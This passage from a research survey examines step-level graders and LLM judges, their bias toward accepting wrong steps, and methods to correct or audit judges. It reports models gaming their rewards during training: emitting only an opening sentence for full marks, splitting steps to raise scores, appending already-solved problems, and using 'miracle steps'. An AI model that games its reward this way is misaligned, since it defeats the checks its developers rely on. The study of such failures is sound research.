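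The step-checking judge did worse on mistakes that nobody had planted. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 of 60 runs where a language model acted as the agent. The judge flagged 6 of those 13 runs, and 4 of the 47 in which the checker found none. It missed runs in which the agent stopped early and sent a reply that sounded like a resolution.

The support desk's procedure also gave the judge a list to compare with the steps. A mathematical solution usually comes without one, so a judge can more easily grade every step as correct without noticing that one is missing. In *C2-Faith* (2026), GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini all gave too much credit to reasoning chains with some of the middle steps removed.

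### Graders that accept wrong steps

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) that step graders are also biased toward plausible but wrong reasoning. They attribute part of this bias to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the full solutions are. A grader trained on these labels one step at a time gets far more examples of correct steps than wrong ones, and may learn to accept steps too readily.

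The gap between the two percentages comes partly from how Lightman and colleagues collected the data. They chose to show labelers wrong solutions that their current best grader had scored highly. For most of the data, labelers also stopped at the first wrong step, so a solution whose first mistake is at step 4 contributes three correct steps and one wrong one. In an early phase without this selection, 85.1% of the solutions ended in the right answer. Only 58.6% of the labeled steps in that phase were correct, because labelers also graded alternative versions of each step.

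The bias is large. Agrawal and colleagues tested several graders on PRMBench, a test of step grading, and report how often each accepted correct steps and how often it accepted wrong ones. The last column gives balanced accuracy, which can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Grader | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% | 58% |
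| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% | 63% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 41.8% | 71% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% | 63% |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the smaller of the two graders Zhang and colleagues built, had been the best of its size on ProcessBench, but here it accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong steps.

GenPRM makes the opposite error, rejecting nearly half of the correct steps. Its balanced accuracy is almost the same as Qwen's, so by that measure the two distinguish right steps from wrong ones about equally well. They differ mainly in how readily they accept a step. Overcrediting is common among these graders, but grading each step doesn't always lead to it.

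GenPRM and ThinkPRM are generative graders. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a generative grader writes a critique of a step before scoring it, while a discriminative one, such as Qwen's, outputs a score directly. Writing a critique may make a grader more likely to find fault, but the table can't show that because these models differ in too many other ways.

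Agrawal and colleagues' remedy, called PRISM, trains the grader on pairs. Each pair consists of a correct and a wrong next step for the same partial solution, and training minimizes

loss = −log σ(r(correct step) − r(wrong step))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on how far the correct step outscores the wrong one, so the grader gains nothing by giving both a high score.

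PRM800K provided about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues used later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps. For instance, they would treat a line stating the final root of a quadratic equation as wrong if it came before the simplification. This raised the total to about 220,000 pairs, some of which they later discarded as too hard. Because a premature line may still be true, a grader trained on these pairs learns partly whether a step belongs at that point.

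With PRISM, the Qwen grader accepted 47.1% of wrong steps, down from 69.3%, but rejected 12.7% of correct steps, up from 4.3%. Its balanced accuracy rose from 63% to 70%, so it became better at telling correct steps from wrong ones as well as stricter. When trained on the extra data with the usual step-by-step loss, the grader still accepted 67.0% of wrong steps, which suggests that most of the gain came from the comparisons.

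The improvement did not carry over to ProcessBench. On its olympiad problems, the retrained grader located the first error in 58.5% of faulty solutions, up from 54.6%, but recognized only 72.6% of the error-free ones, down from 85.5%, so its F1 score fell from 66.7 to 64.8. The scores on the two easier sets of problems changed by less than a point.

### A ceiling on Best-of-N

Accepting wrong solutions puts a limit on Best-of-N selection that more sampling can't remove. Suppose a grader simply accepts or rejects each solution, and the system picks one of the accepted solutions at random. Let p be the share of solutions that are correct, a the grader's false-positive rate and b its false-negative rate. The grader's pass rate is then

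q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

The chance that it accepts at least one of N solutions is 1 − (1 − q)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows. From then on, the chance of picking a correct solution is just the share of accepted solutions that are correct:

p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

If the grader never rejects a correct solution, b is 0 and the ceiling becomes

p / (p + (1 − p)a)

If a model solves a problem 20% of the time (p = 0.2), the Qwen grader's rate of a = 0.693 gives a ceiling of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.693), or about 0.27. PRISM's rate of 0.471 raises the ceiling to 0.35, and a rate of 0.05 would raise it to 0.83. At the Qwen rate, the grader already has a better than 99% chance of accepting at least one of four samples, so a thousand more would add almost nothing.

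These figures are only an illustration because they apply a rate for single steps to whole solutions, whose scores depend on many steps and on how the system combines them. Real graders also give finer scores than accept or reject. If better solutions tend to get higher scores, picking the highest-scoring one can exceed this ceiling.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false positives cap performance, while false negatives only slow the search. The claim about false negatives holds when the grader makes no false positives. When it makes both mistakes, the ceiling depends on (1 − b)/a, the rate at which it accepts correct solutions divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, so rejecting correct solutions lowers the ceiling too. Including false negatives lowers the illustrative ceilings to 0.26 for the original Qwen grader and 0.32 for PRISM. GenPRM's ceiling is 0.33, even though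 it rejects nearly half of the correct steps. With many samples, a grader that rejects a lot can therefore be as useful for Best-of-N as one that looks more balanced.

The same false positives matter more when a grader scores partial solutions during a search, because the model can build on a wrong step the grader accepted and never go back to correct it. They can also distort what a model learns when step scores are used as its reward.

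### Consistent with what?

A step grader might look for errors in the mathematics, or only check that each line fits the ones around it. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing or altering parts of the input to four small reward models, three of which were process reward models.

In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and an outcome grader or a step grader picked one. The table shows the share of right answers, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems.

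| What the grader saw | Outcome grader | Step grader |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Full solution without the question | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Full solution with another problem's question | 24.0% | 23.2% |

Without a grader, the model answered correctly 24.8% of the time. Both graders therefore provided roughly three-quarters of their usual benefit when the question was left out of their input. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly assess whether a solution is coherent, not whether it solves the problem.

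The graders may still rely on the question to some extent. A solution usually repeats the question's numbers, so a grader can often reconstruct the problem from the solution and check the arithmetic. Removing the question also hurt the outcome grader about as much as removing half of the solution, which is evidence against the claim that the question matters little. When the graders were given a mismatched question, their picks became no better than chance, as one would expect if every candidate looked equally wrong.

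Xu and colleagues also changed the numbers in the question without changing the solution. This changed the scores more than removing the question did, especially on primary-school arithmetic. They present this as a sign that the graders rely on consistency, but a solution to a problem with different numbers is usually wrong, so a good grader should change its score too. They measured only the size of the change, not whether the score went down.

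Grading each step can still miss a solution that misreads the question and then reasons correctly from the misreading. Each line follows from the one before it, so a grader that gives the question little weight has no basis for marking a step wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' wrong solutions often take this form. Grading more steps doesn't help if the grader compares each step only with the others.

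### Whether the text shows which steps mattered

Graders that estimate the chance of success also face the problem that a step's text may not show how much the step changed that chance. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model's attempt at a geometry problem. One remark in the attempt suggests that the problem may have been set up wrongly, and a later one suggests that a particular point may be misplaced. The two remarks look equally important, but the first had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the second exposed a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

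Du and colleagues measured the importance of a step by its advantage, which is the chance of success after the step minus the chance before it:

advantage of step t = v_t − v_(t−1)

In most of their tests, a rollout counted as a success if it reached the same final answer as the original solution, whether or not that answer was right. They ran 50 rollouts from each step and called a step consequential if it changed the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. In solutions by Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode off, only 1.8% of steps were consequential.

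They then asked four Qwen models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to pick out these steps from the text. The larger models did better than chance, but even the best scored only about a ninth of the maximum that the noise in the rollouts would allow.

Training the graders on rollout results helped much more with wrong solutions than with right ones. Du and colleagues looked at the 0.5% of steps that each trained grader ranked as most important. In wrong solutions, 55% to 60% of the steps chosen by the stronger graders were consequential, close to the limit set by the noise. In right solutions, only 8% to 16% of the steps chosen by the trained graders were consequential, against a limit of 72%. The consequential step in wrong solutions was often the line that stated the final answer, which may explain part of the graders' success there.

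Information about which steps matter does seem to exist inside the model. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can predict a step's importance from the model's internal activity, even before the model writes the next step, but not accurately from the text alone. That study defines importance by which steps can be removed, so the two results support each other but measure slightly different things.

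Importance is also different from correctness. If a model would almost certainly have worked out 7 × 13 anyway, writing "7 × 13 = 91" has an advantage of zero, even though the solution may depend on it. Du and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against graders that try to estimate the chance of success from the text. They are much weaker evidence about graders that look for the first error, because such a grader can check whether 7 × 13 is 91 from the line itself.

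## What models learn when they are trained on step grades

A step grader that accepts some wrong steps can still help choose between finished solutions. Training is a harder test of the grader, because it keeps shifting what the model writes toward whatever scores higher. If wording alone can raise the score, the model is likely to learn that wording.

Many of the experiments use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model makes several attempts at a problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the rest of the group:

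relative reward = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If every attempt gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from the problem.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of process reward model, first on edited solutions and then as the only source of reward in training. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance that a solution will succeed. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the grader that accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong steps in PRMBench, looks for the first error.

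### Harmless edits and real errors

For the first test, GPT-4o edited solutions from ProcessBench or their questions. Four kinds of edit kept the meaning, and the other four removed the question or introduced an error or mismatch. GPT-4o also checked the edits, and the researchers inspected cases where the score moved by more than 0.5. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the table shows the average change for the 7-billion-parameter version of each grader.

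| Edit | Qwen grader | Skywork grader |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Different order within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| No question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| False assumption in the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |

Harmless changes in wording or length had little effect on either grader's scores. The two graders differed far more in how they scored errors. In one original question, Jeff walks 3 miles to work and back five times a week. The edited question changes this to 8 miles and seven times a week, but the solution still uses the old numbers. The Qwen grader penalized such mismatches heavily, and the Skywork grader penalized them about half as much. When a solution contained an unfounded assumption, such as that two numbers are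 both greater than 20, the Skywork grader lowered the score by only 0.15 on average.

The results for unrelated questions are unclear because the paper's text and table contradict each other. According to the text, the Skywork grader reliably detects the mismatch, with drops clustering around 0.8, while the Qwen grader mostly misses it. But the table gives the Qwen grader the larger average drop. It also gives the Skywork grader an average change of −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of the solutions could have lost 0.8 or more.

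The results for false assumptions conflict in a similar way. According to one figure caption, the Qwen grader misses these errors, but in the table it penalizes them by 0.78. A partial explanation given in the text is that the grader took a full point off many of these solutions and almost nothing off others.

### High rewards, almost no right answers

Tiwari and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. The model's only reward was the score from one of the graders. For Skywork, they used the 1.5-billion-parameter version, not the larger one used in the editing test.

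With the Skywork grader, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen grader, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

The model trained with the Skywork grader learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. The one trained with the Qwen grader learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

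The way each grader's step scores became a reward can explain the difference. For Skywork, the reward was the score of the last step, which estimates the chance of success at that point. An opening sentence does little to raise that estimate on a competition problem, so the model had to write something that looked close to a correct answer. For Qwen, the reward was the lowest score of any step:

reward = min(r_1, r_2, …, r_T)

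Adding a step can lower this minimum but never raise it. If the opening sentence scores 0.99 and the next three steps score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the full solution scores 0.40, whereas the opening sentence alone would score 0.99. A model that usually gets the mathematics wrong therefore scores highest when it doesn't attempt any.

The sentence contained no error, so a perfect error detector would have given it the same high score as the Qwen grader did. The flaw was rewarding the absence of errors without requiring an answer.

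This explanation fits both outcomes, but Tiwari and colleagues didn't test it by using the minimum with Skywork or the last step with Qwen. The two graders also differed in size and training, which may have contributed.

### How much of the gain came from wording

To find out what the Skywork grader had rewarded, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to 2025 AIME problems, which weren't in the model's training data. Rewording should keep the mathematics and remove any phrasing that happens to raise the grader's scores.

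The average reward on these problems was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it. Rewording the trained model's solutions brought it down to 0.472. The share of the gain that depended on wording is therefore

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%

The same kind of edit had lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only 0.02 in the earlier test. A likely reason is that ordinary solutions seldom contain the phrasing that the grader overrates, while training had made it common in the trained model's solutions. If so, a grader can pass a test on ordinary text and still be easy to exploit in training. But the two tests used different sizes of Skywork grader, and the smaller one may be easier to exploit, as it was in an automated search for strings of text that raise the score.

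The 43% is only a rough estimate, because Tiwari and colleagues don't report how rewording affects the untrained model's solutions. If it lowered their average by 0.02 as well, to 0.226, the gain that remains after rewording would be 0.246 out of 0.395, and the share due to wording would be 38%. GPT-4o may also have changed more than the wording, especially in solutions that were already muddled.

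Tiwari and colleagues call the remaining 57% the content component, but it doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, since accuracy hardly improved during training. Extra steps, a more elaborate method or a definite final answer would all remain after rewording, and each could raise the score of a wrong solution.

### Are step graders only fluency detectors?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models work as "fluency detectors" rather than as checks on reasoning. The Qwen grader's results don't fit this description. Changing the numbers in a question lowered the grader's average score by 0.85, even though the solution remained exactly as fluent. The sentence that earned a perfect reward in training also did so because it contained no mistakes, not because it read like good mathematics.

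The label suits the Skywork grader better. It barely penalized false assumptions, and much of the reward it gave in training depended on phrasing. But even this grader took off 0.45 when the numbers didn't match, so it was checking something besides style.

Both graders seem to detect some kinds of error and miss others. Such a grader can be useful on ordinary solutions, where many errors are kinds it detects, but training a model on its grades favors the errors it misses.

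### Problems too hard to learn from

The low accuracy in these training runs may be due as much to the difficulty of the problems as to the graders. If a model solves a problem 3% of the time, all eight attempts in a group will fail 78% of the time. A reward based on the correct answer would then be zero for every attempt, and the model would learn nothing from that group. Tiwari and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on correct answers, and such a model might also have stayed near 4%. Their experiment shows that rewards can rise sharply without accuracy improving, but it doesn't show that a different reward would have taught this model to solve AIME problems.

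Both kinds of reward failed in a study of simpler puzzles. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on long chains of deductions. In one data set, the model has to work out the price of a restaurant dish from statements comparing prices. Half of the puzzles lack a necessary statement, so their right answer is "Unknown".

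When rewarded only for the final answer, all three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time. They got every unsolvable puzzle right and every solvable one wrong, scoring 50%. On a second data set, about logical implications, the same reward worked better for two of the models, which scored 61% and 78%. Guessing would give 50%.

Liu and colleagues also tried many forms of step reward. They divided the reasoning into steps by sentence, line or explicit tags. They gave the reasoning and the answer separate rewards, or combined the two in a weighted sum. The step scores came from an AI judge, from a program that compared intermediate values with the correct ones, or from measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these designs gave the models a useful signal on either data set.

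The program failed even though polished writing can't influence a comparison of numbers, so graders swayed by such writing can't be the whole reason step rewards fail. But Liu and colleagues publish no scores for these attempts, so it isn't clear whether the models exploited the rewards or just failed to learn from them.

The models did improve when their training included some correct solutions. On the price puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 50% to 97% when it trained on easier puzzles first, and to 99% when Liu and colleagues added a correct worked solution to each group of attempts.

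### Outcome rewards, step rewards and both

One argument for step rewards is that an outcome reward reinforces wrong steps when the final answer is right and discourages correct steps when it is wrong. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. In solutions with the right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct.

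Few experiments train the same model with different rewards and also measure whether its reasoning is sound. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) does both, using Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on primary-school arithmetic. A program compared each calculation with a reference solution. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched, with a penalty for very long solutions. The table gives accuracy on 1,319 problems, and its last column shows how many solutions in a sample of 45 had no contradictions, invalid moves or unsupported jumps.

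| Reward | Right answers | Solutions with valid reasoning (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 25 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 10 |
| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 27 |
| 50% steps, 50% outcome | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% outcome | 49.3% | Not reported |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 18 |

Rewarding only the steps produced the most right answers but the least valid reasoning. The abstract says that step rewards made the steps more valid, but the paper's results suggest the opposite. The step-trained model's solutions also differed from the reference solutions by about 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6 for the model trained on outcomes. Palandye and colleagues describe these solutions as detailed but sometimes repetitive, with detours before they returned to the right calculation. Rewarding individual steps does little to train the model to make them fit together.

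Giving the outcome a weight of 10% nearly tripled the number of valid solutions and lowered accuracy by less than 3 points. With only 45 problems, the difference between 10 and 18 valid solutions could be due to chance, but the difference between 10 and 27 is unlikely to be. Each reward was used in only one training run. In the accuracy test, the untrained model had to answer without writing any steps, which exaggerates the accuracy gains from training.

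Rewarding the solution as a whole did much better on soundness. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, changing only the reward. One copy earned a point for a right final answer. The other was scored from 0 to 10 on how well its full solution met criteria written for that problem, such as justifying each assumption and linking each step to the one before.

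A "miracle step" is a jump to the correct result with no valid derivation. The model may remember the answer from its earlier training. Mang and colleagues made the outcome-trained model answer without any reasoning. The correct answer was among its 64 most likely replies for 83% of the problems where it had used a miracle step, compared with 63% of the problems where its solution had reached the right answer but had some other flaw. An outcome reward reinforces this shortcut because the final answer is right.

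With the criteria-based reward, the number of miracle steps in the test solutions fell from 175 to 50. Solutions that ignored a necessary condition, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero, fell from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to the solutions being longer and more detailed.

Each model also made 1,024 attempts at every problem from the 2024 AIME. The outcome-trained model reached the right answer at least once on about 58% of the problems, but reached it by sound reasoning on only 26.7%. For the other model, the figures were about 84% and 62.6%. On about 73% of the problems, then, the outcome-trained model never reached the right answer by sound reasoning. Counting only final answers would have treated a little under half of those failures (31 of the 73 percentage points) as successes.

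Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria, supplied the scores that trained the grader, and labeled which test solutions were sound, so the test could favor a grader trained to meet Gemini's standards. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's labels with those of human experts and found good agreement and no sign of this bias. Their grader also scores whole solutions, so its success doesn't show that ordinary step grading works. In their test of finding right answers with unsound reasoning, a standard step grader had an F1 score of 0.38, compared with 0.69 for their own.

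### When the grader is better

Other comparisons measure only accuracy, but they show how much the grader matters. Gadetsky and colleagues built two step graders with the same design and training solutions. They trained one on human labels and the other without labels, using the probabilities that a language model gave to each step being correct.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the human-labeled grader as the reward collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations, while training it with the unlabeled grader finished without any sign of reward hacking. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47% on three sets of problems after training with the unlabeled grader, compared with 43% after training on correct final answers. But both graders failed with a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, and adding an outcome reward on 10% of the problems didn't reliably prevent these failures.

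Gadetsky and colleagues don't know why the unlabeled grader was more robust. It wasn't because it was exceptionally good at finding errors, since they acknowledge that the best supervised graders may do better on ProcessBench.

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a 14-billion-parameter grader that explained its check of each step before giving a verdict on the solution. Only the verdict counted as the reward. The model averaged 47.4% on six tests, compared with 43.9% after training on correct answers. On three of those tests, training with the grader beat training on correct answers only when the grader explained its checks. The model scored 41.1% with explanations, 34.0% when the grader labeled the steps without explaining them, and about 38% after training on correct answers.

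### Exploiting the count of steps

Even this stronger grader became exploitable when Rahman and colleagues included the step scores in the reward directly. One version was

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

where the verdict is 1 or 0. Suppose the grader rejects a solution with three correct steps and one wrong one. It earns 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. If the model splits the three correct steps into nine, it earns 0.4 × 9/10 = 0.36 for the same mathematics. The model did learn to break simple operations into many small steps.

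Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the model learned to put its whole solution into a single step. Without format rules, models also attached an unrelated problem they had already solved. The grader gave full marks for the attached problem, while accuracy fell almost to zero.

Similar failures occur outside mathematics. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), an agent's step reward kept rising while its success rate peaked and then fell. Training several graders on different parts of the data didn't help, because their scores all rose together. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a judge and rewarded it for critiques that resembled human ones. The judge learned to repeat the same critique, and its verdicts got worse.

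### Is step grading at fault, or the grader?

Outcome grading can also make a model collapse into empty replies. The judge that accepted "Thought process:" led to almost the same result, even though it had the correct answer for comparison. That judge was wrong to accept a reply that didn't contain the answer. The Qwen step grader, by contrast, correctly found no error in an empty sentence, but the reward formula turned that into full marks.

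A better grader would have prevented the first collapse but not the second. It would also reduce the reward for elaborate wrong solutions like those the Skywork grader encouraged. But it can't fix a formula that rewards silence or splitting steps. In Palandye and colleagues' experiment, the program checked each calculation against a reference, and the model still learned to write incoherent solutions.

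Step grades are safer when the reward also requires a right answer. *VeriGate* (2026) argues for this combination on the grounds that a check against a known answer is more reliable than a learned step grader. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that adding a check of the steps to an outcome reward raised accuracy on harder problems by 4% to 5%. In one version, the model got the outcome reward only if the steps also passed. Under that rule, neither an empty sentence nor an elaborate wrong solution gets a reward. A model can still be rewarded for fooling the step grader, but only with solutions that an outcome reward alone would have accepted.

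*Beyond Correctness* (2025) used the same Qwen grader that led to the empty sentence, but only to choose among solutions with right answers. Claude judged that 26% of these solutions had flawed reasoning. Discarding the half with the worst step scores removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with 50% if half were discarded at random. About 18% of the remaining solutions would then be flawed. The improvement from this weak grader is modest, but the model can't get any reward by leaving out the answer.

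The balance between the two rewards can also change during training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained an agent to edit videos. With a fixed weight on the step reward, the agent kept gathering evidence but often stopped before producing a final result, and its outcome reward began to fall after 30 updates. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem, and the agent still reasoned longer and reflected more often than with the fixed weight.

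## Whether judges can be corrected or need outside evidence

Step grades were safest in training when the model also had to reach a known correct answer. When nobody knows the answer, a developer can try to remove the judge's preference for form or give the judge evidence from outside the text it is grading.

Warning prompts, retraining on graded examples, combined prompting strategies and contrastive training each fixed some errors and left others. Three methods from 2026 instead intervene in the judge's internal activity, its stated confidence or its reasoning.

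### Finding bias inside the judge

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked for bias in a judge's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. They took answers to 4,500 questions and added cues that didn't change the content, such as claims that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful or that its author had carefully revised it. Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10.

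A claim that the answer was carefully revised is the cue most like a reflective phrase in a reasoning chain. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's scores by 0.8 points on average, while a few extra explanatory phrases or scholarly terms raised them by less than 0.2. Negative cues had larger effects. A note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered the same judge's scores by 1.6 points.

To find the direction of a bias, the researchers compared the judge's activations for an answer with and without the cue, and summarized the difference over many pairs. They then changed the activations at one layer of the model:

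h′ = h + αv

Adding the direction to the judge's activations for an answer without the cue reproduced the biased score. Subtracting it for an answer with the cue brought the score back close to the original. Random directions of the same length had less than about a tenth of the effect, so this direction influences the score.

Xu and colleagues present this as a probe, not as a way to remove bias. They tested it on three negative cues in small open-weight judges, so the results show that an unfair penalty can be undone, but not that unearned credit for careful-looking text can be. They also subtracted the direction only from answers they knew had been affected. In ordinary use, nobody would know which answers those were.

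Detecting doubtful verdicts may be more practical than correcting them. A simple classifier used the judge's activations to predict whether a negative cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. On three unfamiliar sets of questions, its AUC was 0.82, against 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. A more complex classifier did better on familiar questions but reached only 0.75 on the unfamiliar ones. A detector like this could send doubtful verdicts to a person, but building it requires access to the judge's activations.

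### Correcting the judge's confidence

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) leaves the judge unchanged and corrects its confidence afterwards. Suppose that when the first of two answers is much longer, a judge is 80% confident in it on average, but people prefer it only 60% of the time. The judge is then overconfident by 20 points in that group of comparisons. In general, the bias for a group g is the largest such gap in any band of confidence I:

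bias = max over I of |E[Y − f | group g, f in I]|

Y is 1 if people preferred the first answer and 0 if they preferred the second, and f is the judge's confidence in the first. The method, called CallM, tries to make this gap small for many groups at once, a goal known as multicalibration. It works in four steps:

1. The judge compares two answers and states its confidence in the first.
2. A language model, which in the main tests was the same one that served as the judge, converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content and style. CallM subtracts one list from the other and compresses the result.
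3. Using comparisons that people have already labeled, an algorithm searches these numbers and the judge's confidence for groups where the judge is too confident or not confident enough. It adjusts the confidence for those groups and repeats the search.
4. The corrected confidence decides the verdict, with the first answer winning at 50% or above.

The paper proves that CallM limits any bias whose pattern of errors appears in the numbers from the second step, even if nobody named that bias in advance.

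On five sets of comparisons, CallM reduced the calibration error linked to position by a median of 64%, to length by 60%, and to the judge's own model family by 46%. The best results from other methods were 36%, 22% and 31%. Telling CallM which answer was longer reduced the length error by a further 32% on average. Accuracy also rose by an average of 4.6 points. If the correction lowers confidence in an answer from 80% to 40%, the verdict switches to the other answer, which people prefer 60% of the time.

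But accuracy here means agreement with human preferences, so if most people prefer lists, even a perfectly calibrated judge will choose a list over equally good prose. Correctness labels could replace the preferences, but they would have to come from outside the judge.

### Having a second model audit the first

In *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a second model, the auditor, reads the first one's reasoning and answer, then gives the final verdict. The auditor gets no warning about bias. Nine models first answered exam questions alone, with four kinds of misleading cue: a claim about the majority, an expert's endorsement, an irrelevant remark and the user's own opinion. Five of them then audited Qwen2.5-72B on the same kinds of question. The table shows each model's accuracy alone and as Qwen's auditor.

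| Auditor | Majority | Expert | Irrelevant remark | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen alone) | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% → 88.7% | 78.0% → 82.8% | 93.5% → 94.0% | 59.5% → 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5% → 41.5% | 50.5% → 58.5% | 93.5% → 79.0% | 62.5% → 69.0% |
| GLM-5 | 72.5% → 57.5% | 59.0% → 71.5% | 89.5% → 93.0% | 88.5% → 89.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 86.5% → 72.5% | 75.5% → 62.0% | 95.0% → 90.5% | 81.5% → 82.5% |
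| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% → 40.0% | 82.0% → 50.0% | 97.0% → 80.5% | 88.0% → 71.5% |

Resistance to a bias did not predict skill at auditing for it. Kimi-K2.5 resisted the majority and expert cues best when it worked alone, but was the worst auditor for both. Wang and colleagues suggest that overturning another model's biased reasoning is a separate skill. That can't fully explain the result, because Kimi would have scored about 83% on the majority cue by approving everything Qwen wrote. It scored 40%, so it must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one in at least about 43% of cases.

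The researchers then used half of the questions to choose the best auditor for each bias and tested those choices on the other half. They used GLM-5 for the user's opinion and GPT-4o for the other biases. Average accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o audited everything and 80.5% with no audit. When the selection rule left out the models' past results as auditors, Kimi was chosen every time and accuracy fell to 66.0%.

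But Kimi alone averaged 88.6% over the full set of questions, so replacing Qwen would have worked about as well as auditing it. The method is meant for developers who can't replace their judge, and they have to specify which bias is present. The final test had only 100 questions per bias.

A judge can also check its own verdicts for bias. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), Gemma 4 26B critiqued its verdict for a named bias and then judged again, which raised its accuracy on a test of length bias from 76.4% to 91.6%. This too requires someone to know which bias to look for.

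### What a better judge still can't see

Even an unbiased judge can't find an error that the text doesn't reveal. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't include the cost. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it pointed out that one included a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

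Three judges assessed a collection of claims with and without the source documents. Their balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without the sources and 77.5% to 79.5% with them. The worst judge with the sources beat the best judge without them, although the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. In a related test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source found 98% of the errors that it found with the whole source.

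Feedback from an uninformed judge can also make answers worse. In a test of following instructions, a system's answers initially met 84% of the requirements. After it revised them on the advice of a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, they met 70%. Simply telling the system to revise raised the initial 84% to 87%, and giving it an accurate list of its failures raised it to 90%.

### Four kinds of outside check

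| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | The answer matches one already known | Whether the reference is right and complete, and whether the reasoning is sound |
| Executed tests | The program works on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and requirements that nobody wrote down |
| Formal proof checking | Every step follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement matches the original question |
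| Record of what was done | The report agrees with the logs, data and code | Whether the record is true and complete |

A reference answer works best when a question has one right answer. Even then, the reference may leave out acceptable alternatives. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges with references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. For news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, Kumar and colleagues found that giving the judge a correct reference summary helped no more than showing it only the output.

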